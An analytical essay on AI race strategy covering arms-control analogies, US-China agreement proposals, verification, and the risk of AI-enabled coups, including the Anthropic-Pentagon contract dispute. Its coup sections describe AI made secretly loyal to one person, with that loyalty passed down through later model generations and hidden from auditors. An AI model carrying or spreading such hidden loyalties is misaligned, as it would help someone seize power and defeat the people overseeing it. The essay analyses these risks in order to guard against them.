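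Regular diplomacy can help a little with the type shift problem, because each meeting gives a rival newer evidence about American aims. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on advanced AI, with a meeting due by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) adds that they will set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Within a week Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). In November he and Xi agreed that people should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither government explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). None of this required either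 side to give up much, so by Patell and Guest's standard it is weak evidence of restraint.

### The Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Aschenbrenner takes his model from the nuclear agreements of the 1950s and 1960s. But the United States had already made an offer in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. The financier Bernard Baruch presented it to a new United Nations commission on 14 June. Under his plan, an international authority would own or manage uranium mines and every plant that could make material for a bomb, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

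Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban bombs and destroy existing ones before agreeing on inspections. Each order left one country exposed. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and stopped its own work while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs without being able to check whether the Soviet Union was making any. On 1 July, early in the talks, the United States tested a bomb at Bikini Atoll. The commission approved Baruch's plan in late December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949.

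The American nuclear monopoly did not get the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan in 1946. The United States had only a handful of bombs, and Stalin was already building his own with the help of spies, so he had good reason to expect the monopoly to end. Chinese leaders who were eight months behind in AI, or even two years, might reason the same way. Baruch's offer was also more generous than Aschenbrenner's in one respect, because the United States would eventually have given up its own weapons. Aschenbrenner could reply that a coalition with superintelligence would be much further ahead than the United States was in 1946. That lead might make the coalition's offer harder to refuse, but it would also make the offer much more frightening while the rival could still fight.

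The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 did far better. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Only nine have them today, and about 190 countries have joined the treaty. Many of the countries that gave up the option of building them lost little, because a nuclear-armed ally protected them. When South Korea started a secret weapons program in the 1970s, American pressure helped end it, partly because South Korea depended on American troops.

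The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their weapons in return for a vague promise to negotiate disarmament, and China, one of the five, joined only in 1992. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The countries that agreed to forgo the bomb were mostly ones that could manage without it, and the treaty left several powers able to deter one another.

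Some features of the treaty would carry over to AI. Only a few factories can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could track chips as they track uranium. Access to civilian AI could reward countries that stayed out of the race, and smaller countries with an American guarantee might well accept the terms. But better algorithms let fewer chips do the same work, and algorithms can't be kept under guard as uranium can. Rendall and colleagues expect such improvements to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware, and tracking chips would then no longer be enough.

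### Agreements before anyone wins

Under other proposals, rivals would reach an agreement while the outcome is still uncertain. In January 2026, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, published two such proposals by the philosopher William MacAskill.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a joint project with nine founding members: the United States, its four partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and four countries essential to making chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The United States would have 52 percent of the votes and could make most decisions alone. Decisions about which aims to give the AI, or whether to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The leaders of every founding country could shut down the project's data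 centres. Each country would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and nobody could unlock them unless six founders agreed.

A president who wanted to use the AI against another country would therefore need the help of several allies, which would restrain the president more reliably than a promise. But China would have no such control over the project. A country that stayed outside and stopped training frontier models would get cheap access to some of the project's AI, a promise not to violate its sovereignty, and part of a 10 percent equity stake shared among all such countries. Half of that stake would be divided equally and half by population, so China would get only about 1 percent of the project. MacAskill wants to encourage China to join, and leaves Taiwan out of the founders partly for that reason, but he assumes the United States would not accept China as a founder.

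MacAskill models his proposed project on Intelsat, the consortium formed in 1964 to run communications satellites, in which the United States at first held most of the votes. The Soviet Union stayed out and helped set up a competitor, Intersputnik, in 1971. Two satellite networks could coexist without much trouble, but MacAskill's project is supposed to have a monopoly, so a Chinese competitor would defeat its purpose.

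His other proposal, for a global convention, is more modest. The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier AI for one month when a panel of experts judged that an intelligence explosion was about to begin. Countries that also paused, and did not steal model weights, could send delegates to help write treaties on issues such as new weapons and limits on further AI development. The United States would probably still have the final say. MacAskill admits that it might soon be strong enough to ignore the treaties, though he thinks it might keep to them anyway. The timing is the best part of the idea, because other countries would still have some bargaining power and the danger would be much more obvious than it is now.

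### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) is a detailed scenario of what the group thinks governments should do, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree as equals to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, so neither would have to accept a winner's terms.

In *Introducing Plan A*, one of the people who worked on the scenario explains the steps. The two governments would control the supply of new chips, find nearly all the existing ones, and move them to data centres that both could inspect. They would then raise a shared limit on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they would stop at the level of the best human experts and use that AI to work on alignment for several years. China would agree because it was losing and an enforced tie would leave it better off.

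Each country could also destroy the other's computing power. The United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would stop working unless they kept receiving coded messages from the other side. This addresses the power shift problem better than escrow does, because the amount at risk would grow with the AI economy.

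Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that the deal could make a later breakdown much more dangerous. While the two countries hold back their software, they keep adding chips, reaching about 100 times as many by 2033 and about 10,000 times as many by 2040. By the AI Futures Project's own estimate, each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 might take two weeks in 2033, or less than a day in 2040, so a country that cheated could win before anyone had decided how to respond.

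The threat to destroy data centres might not prevent cheating, because carrying it out would ruin both economies. If the United States cheated in 2040, China would have about half as much computing power as the United States. After both sides had destroyed each other's data centres and turned to stored chips, China would have only a tenth as much. Chinese leaders would have to accept that weaker position out of fear of an uncontrolled AI. Forethought suggests freezing the number of chips at first and letting the software improve slowly, which would leave less for a cheater to exploit. However, AI developed this way might be harder to understand.

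Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the two countries would have no agreed way to settle disputes. In one episode of the scenario, they disagree about whether a new training method is safe, and the president and Xi bargain, threaten and shout until Xi gives in. Governments would be reluctant to put their economies at each other's mercy if disputes were settled this way. The scenario's team replies that muddling through would still be better than having no deal, and that it would welcome a better procedure. That is a fair argument that the deal is desirable, but it doesn't make either government more likely to sign.

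### What inspectors would have to show

According to Patell and Guest, verification requires inspectors to confirm that the AI they know about does what its owner claims, and that there is no powerful AI they don't know about. The second task is much harder, since it means proving that something doesn't exist.

How hard it would be to verify compliance depends on the agreement. For MacAskill's project, inspectors would have to show that countries outside it had stopped training frontier models, while the founders could monitor work inside it through their shared control of the weights and data centres. His convention needs proof of only a one-month pause. At the pace METR measured, a country that cheated for that month would end up with AI that could complete tasks about a fifth longer than before, though it could gain far more if an intelligence explosion had already begun. Plan A requires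 verifying nearly everything for more than a decade, including where the world's chips are and, through continuous monitoring, what they are doing.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that inspectors could begin visiting data centres immediately if governments let them in, while chips that reported their own location would be a more advanced option. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion. *Introducing Plan A* expects the monitoring equipment to be ready in one or two years. But Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that the AI Futures Project's own assessment lists much of the core work as not started or not on track. He adds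 that both countries would still have to trust the inspectors, the equipment and the original declarations.

Supporters of the coalition strategy have several reasons to doubt that an agreement would work. Aschenbrenner expects one side to break out of any treaty before the other can respond, and Amodei doubts that autocracies would agree to stop. Inspectors might also learn secrets that helped their own country's AI, and the coalition would give up its lead in return for a promise. MIRI's proposal for a halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would stop dangerous advances in AI but keep current, safe applications available, so the United States could not build on any lead it had. Under Plan A, China would nearly catch up in chips and learn the best algorithms, and Forethought warns that this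 would leave it much better placed to win if the deal collapsed. The record of arms control makes collapse a serious worry. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation.

These doubts are good reasons to test verification before relying on it, but they don't justify postponing it until someone has won. Aschenbrenner's deal would need much the same inspections, because the coalition would have to check that China had stopped. The think tank IFP recommends that the US government build a fully verifiable data centre and fund research on inspection, while tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment extend the American lead and give it more leverage.

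But more leverage may not produce a deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China would see itself as losing, since it leads in batteries, robots, electricity and much else, and might not regard an eight-month gap in AI as fatal. The Plan A team answers that whichever country is falling behind has more reason to want a deal, so the United States would want one more if China caught up. If both are right, the best time for an agreement is while each government can still imagine losing. A coalition that first built a two-year lead would have less reason to offer terms that China could accept.

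## Whether the winners would stay democratic

Claim 6 is that the coalition uses its power with restraint and stays answerable to its citizens. If it doesn't, the strategy fails by its own standard, because its advocates want to win the race to prevent a permanent dictatorship. An agreement with China would not protect Americans from their own government, which would control the same AI.

### Why rulers need other people

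In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, head of the government. Senior civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused to pay him, and millions of workers went on strike. He gave up after four days. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament, but many of them moved slowly and avoided using force. Lawmakers got inside and voted against the decree, and Yoon withdrew it about six hours after announcing it.

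Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that AI could remove this check. If AI surpassed the top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and could control robots that replace soldiers and workers, a ruler could use it to carry out orders that people would refuse. The ruler might also depend less on taxpayers. Governments that get most of their revenue from oil are often less accountable to their citizens, and Forethought thinks relying on taxes from a few AI companies could have the same effect. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, but it already had strong institutions.

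Replacing military commanders with AI could make a coup much easier. Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders, each with an 80 percent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, all 20 will obey only about 1 percent of the time (0.8^20). If 20 copies of one AI system with the same 80 percent chance replace them, the copies will probably all make the same choice, so the chance that all obey rises to about 80 percent. An AI system with only a 1 percent chance of obeying would be as safe as the 20 commanders. Real commanders offer less protection than this suggests, because they watch one another and a coup seldom needs all of them. The risk therefore depends heavily on whom the AI obeys and who can check this.

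### Routes to a coup

The simplest route to a coup is AI that is openly loyal to one leader. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country buys robot soldiers during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which comes first. The head of state later gives an illegal order, and the robots carry it out. This could happen even if nobody was planning a coup when the army bought the robots. The robots wouldn't have to replace the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough for past coups when other forces didn't intervene.

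AI could also be made secretly loyal to one person. At present, a company head who wanted to build this loyalty into a leading model would need help from technical staff, and someone would probably notice. Once AI does the research, he could order it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would make its successor loyal to him too, and this would continue until one of them was running military equipment. Outside inspectors might not detect the loyalty, because the project they were inspecting could have the best tools for finding it.

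Exclusive access to the strongest AI is dangerous even if the army has no robots. A small group could use it to design weapons and build them in automated factories, or to plan election campaigns and find legal loopholes that opponents had missed. Companies already use new models internally before releasing them. At the pace METR measured, a six-month head start would give insiders AI that could complete tasks about three times as long as those the public's AI could complete.

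Forethought calls the risk of an AI-enabled coup alarmingly high, but its scenarios mostly describe how one could happen, not how likely it is. Soldiers have rarely attempted coups in mature democracies. The most plausible danger is probably backsliding, in which an elected leader gradually weakens courts, elections and the press. Backsliding has many precedents and would require less of AI than a coup by a robot army.

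Solving alignment would not remove the danger and might make it worse. A system that reliably did what one person wanted would be under control in the sense that claim 3 requires, but it would also be ideal for a dictator.

### Building in a refusal

Forethought wants developers to train AI to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone plant hidden loyalties. It also recommends that no single official command enough military AI to stage a coup. Different units could answer to different officers, or several people could have to approve large operations. Forethought also wants the armed forces to buy from several suppliers that do not all depend on the same project's AI, and autonomous weapons to have an off switch that works even if their AI malfunctions.

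Developers would also have to enforce these rules against their own executives. Forethought recommends dividing the development process among separate teams, logging how people use internal models, and storing a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places so anyone can check whether the model has changed. Auditors would look for hidden loyalties in the models, the training data and the code. Members of Congress from all major parties would learn what the most advanced systems could do, and trusted outsiders would get access to some of the dangerous systems.

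The hardest part is deciding when AI should refuse orders. A rule against firing on peaceful protesters is fairly clear. But in a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may disagree about what the law is, and the AI may have only the information its operator gives it. An AI that refuses too readily could fail in a real war, while one that defers to the president is little help against a president who wants to stay in power. Forethought has no full answer and admits that a determined leader could remove many of the safeguards. It hopes the safeguards would at least stop people who would seize power only if it were easy.

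### What constitutional institutions can still do

Aschenbrenner's defence of existing institutions has some force. In *Situational Awareness* he points out that the American military could already seize power but never has. The restraints on company heads have been tested for much less time.

But Aschenbrenner relies partly on officers refusing illegal orders, and that restraint weakens if AI does their work. His warning about company heads who no longer need their employees' help applies equally to the director of a government project. He acknowledges that hardly anyone has worked out how the checks and balances would operate.

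His proposal for Senate confirmation would let senators reject an unsuitable director, but it wouldn't give them control over what the director did later. As a stronger check, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a civilian board of technical experts with legal powers from Congress. Developers would have to convince a supermajority of the board that a model was safe before they trained it, used it internally or gave it access to more systems. Junior staff could halt a training run on their own authority, much as any worker at a Toyota factory can stop the production line.

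The board would judge only technical safety. It could stop the project from using a model that might escape, but it could not stop a president from using a technically safe model against political opponents. Hastings-Woodhouse treats the concentration of power as a separate problem, though she wants a plan for responding to a coup inside the project, possibly including an emergency shutdown or military intervention. The armed forces could intervene only if they had enough people and equipment that did not depend on the project's AI.

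Recent events also give some reason to doubt that such a board would stay independent. One of her models is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members need Senate confirmation. President Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025. She also suggests a special inspector general, but Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. A judge ruled that September that he had broken the law by dismissing the inspectors general, but did not reinstate them.

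Katzke and Futerman think a race would weaken these institutions further. They start from the advocates' own assumption that superintelligence could defeat any foreign army. A company, project leader or part of the security establishment that controlled it would then have the same advantage over the rest of the country. Keeping this power accountable would take work in law, ethics and political philosophy as well as engineering, and a fast, secret project would leave little time for that work and little opportunity for the public to take part. They conclude that even an American victory would probably not preserve liberal democracy.

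That conclusion seems too strong, because a project can keep its technical secrets and still answer to Congress and the courts. But secrecy slows their oversight. From 2006 a secret court approved the National Security Agency's collection of records of Americans' phone calls. Most Americans learned of this only in 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents. An appeals court ruled in 2015 that the program went beyond the law, and Congress ended it. That correction took nine years, while Aschenbrenner expects an intelligence explosion to take about one.

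### Amodei's limits and the Pentagon dispute

Amodei proposes limits on how democracies use AI, whoever builds it. His January 2026 essay ranks the actors who might misuse AI to seize power, placing democratic governments second, after the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of AI companies such as his own. He wants democracies to use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He thinks this rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home.

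He finds it harder to decide what limits to set on autonomous weapons and AI strategists, which democracies may need to defend themselves. His main worry is that too few "fingers on the button" could let a handful of people command a drone army without anyone else's help. He suggests giving branches of government other than the executive a direct role in oversight.

Existing law might not stop a democratic government from using AI to surveil its own citizens. Amodei points out that the US government could probably record conversations in public places without violating the Constitution. Until now nobody could have listened to them all, but AI could transcribe them and work out the loyalties of most citizens. He would support new civil liberties laws, and perhaps a constitutional amendment.

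A dispute over similar limits began the same month. Anthropic sold its Claude models to the military under contracts that prohibited using them for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department in January to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept that language. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk. The department then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Trump also told other federal agencies to stop working with the company.

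Hegseth argued that Anthropic's restrictions could compromise military operations, and he and Trump accused the company of endangering American lives with ideological posturing. Anthropic replied that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violated fundamental rights (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The company also accused the government of punishing it for its views.

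The courts have disagreed. Hegseth had acted under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). She also blocked the government-wide ban and an order barring military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that an overly constrained model might shut down during an important operation.

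On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse thought the court would probably agree, since it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

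The Pentagon's position has some democratic merit. Voters elect the president, who appoints the defense secretary, but they don't elect the head of Anthropic. A country might reasonably not want a supplier to decide in the middle of a war which lawful uses of a weapon to allow. Aschenbrenner's case against private control supports this position. But requiring uses to be lawful would not rule out the cases that worry Amodei most, where AI makes an old legal gap far more dangerous.

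The dispute also suggests that contracts are a weak safeguard. Forethought recommended them partly because a government cannot change a supplier's terms on its own. That was true in 2026, but the Pentagon could exclude the supplier, and the Pentagon already had contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. It kept its limits, but other companies may now be less willing to insist on theirs. Lin's ruling shows that courts can still restrain the executive, at least outside the Pentagon's own purchases. A federal law would be a better safeguard than a contract because it could bind the Pentagon and all its suppliers.

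The court's concern about models shutting down reflects a deeper conflict over whether military AI should be able to refuse orders. Democratic armies accept that a soldier might refuse an illegal order, but the Pentagon treats a model that might refuse as defective equipment. If that view prevails, it will be difficult to win support for the refusals that Forethought wants to build into military AI.

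### Who would control the coalition

Allies could provide another check through the rule of mutual consent that Aschenbrenner borrows from the Quebec Agreement, but that rule covers only attacks on other countries. It would give allies no say if an American president used the AI against Americans.

It also isn't obvious who belongs in a coalition of democracies. Portugal helped found NATO while it was a dictatorship, Greece remained a member under military rule from 1967 to 1974, and the treaty has no procedure for expelling a member. The United States has changed which countries it treats as close partners on AI. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have let 18 close partners buy advanced chips freely, but it left out Poland, a NATO member. The Trump administration scrapped the rule that May and backed a huge data centre project in the United Arab Emirates. In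 December it launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure the AI supply chain. Japan and South Korea joined, as did Qatar and the Emirates, which are ruled by monarchs. A coalition that chooses its members for their chips, money and electricity may be strong, but it can't count on all of them to defend democracy.

Allies of the United States have a lot of power over the supply of new chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced ones, Taiwan makes most of those chips, and South Korea makes much of their memory. But most of the world's AI computing power is already in the United States, and so are the companies with the best models. If the Netherlands stopped exporting the machines, the United States could keep using its existing AI for years. It could also retaliate, since ASML makes the light source, a crucial part of the machines, in San Diego.

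A founding country's veto over how the AI is used would therefore need a physical means of enforcement. Between 1959 and 1963, Britain hosted American Thor nuclear missiles that could be launched only with two keys, one held by a British officer and the other by an American. Britain could block a launch from its own soil, but not the launch of American missiles based elsewhere. MacAskill's proposal to split the encrypted model weights among the founding countries would extend shared control to the whole project. Washington would have to give up sole control of its most powerful weapon, but in 1946 Congress refused even to keep sharing nuclear secrets with Britain.

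American policy in 2025 and 2026 made such a concession look less likely and more necessary. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week to pressure its government, and in April it announced tariffs on most of its allies. In January 2026 Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs because they opposed his plan to acquire Greenland from Denmark, a NATO ally. He dropped the threat within days, after talks with NATO's secretary general. The alliances survived, and cooperation on chips continued. But allies have learned that Washington may use their dependence as leverage, which gives them good reason to want their own AI. If they build it, they will be better able to resist American pressure, and the coalition will be less centralized than Aschenbrenner wanted.

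### One project or several

A single national project makes some dangers easier to manage. It can set one threshold for pausing, whereas a company that pauses may lose to a less careful competitor, as Hastings-Woodhouse observes. It can also pay for better security and more safety research. In the race models of Armstrong and colleagues, fewer competitors usually meant less danger.

Forethought prefers several AI projects to one as a way to prevent a coup. If one project is far ahead, nobody else can properly inspect its AI for hidden loyalties, and every part of the government will depend on the same systems. The leading project also has less reason to share its best models if it has no competitors. Several projects of similar ability could examine one another's work.

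Whether this helps depends on how much damage one compromised supplier could do. Suppose each supplier independently has a 10 percent chance of having a hidden loyalty.

| Suppliers of military AI | Compromised suppliers needed for a coup | Chance that there are enough |
|---|---|---|
| One | One | 10 percent |
| Three | One | 27 percent |
| Three | Two | about 3 percent |
| Three | Three | 0.1 percent |

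With three suppliers, the risk rises if any one of them can overpower the other two, and falls sharply if none can. The last two figures probably overstate the danger, because two compromised systems might serve different people. But they would understate it if all three suppliers used the same AI to write their code, since a single hidden loyalty could then spread to all of them.

If the government does create a single project, Forethought wants it to be a partnership with companies, several of which would sell access to its models. Congress, the courts and ideally allied governments would oversee it, and no official would have too much power to act alone. Alternatively, the government could keep several laboratories separate and give them the same protection against spies and the same rules for pausing. This would avoid some of the dangers of a single project, but more people would know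 the secrets, and the laboratories would still compete.

Keeping several projects might not prevent one from dominating in an intelligence explosion. In late 2026 the leading American laboratories had models of similar ability, but the first to automate its research could leave the others behind, as the coalition hopes to do to China. The government would then have a single dominant project even if it hadn't planned one. It would need working safeguards by then, and in a close race any delay to build them would reduce the coalition's lead.
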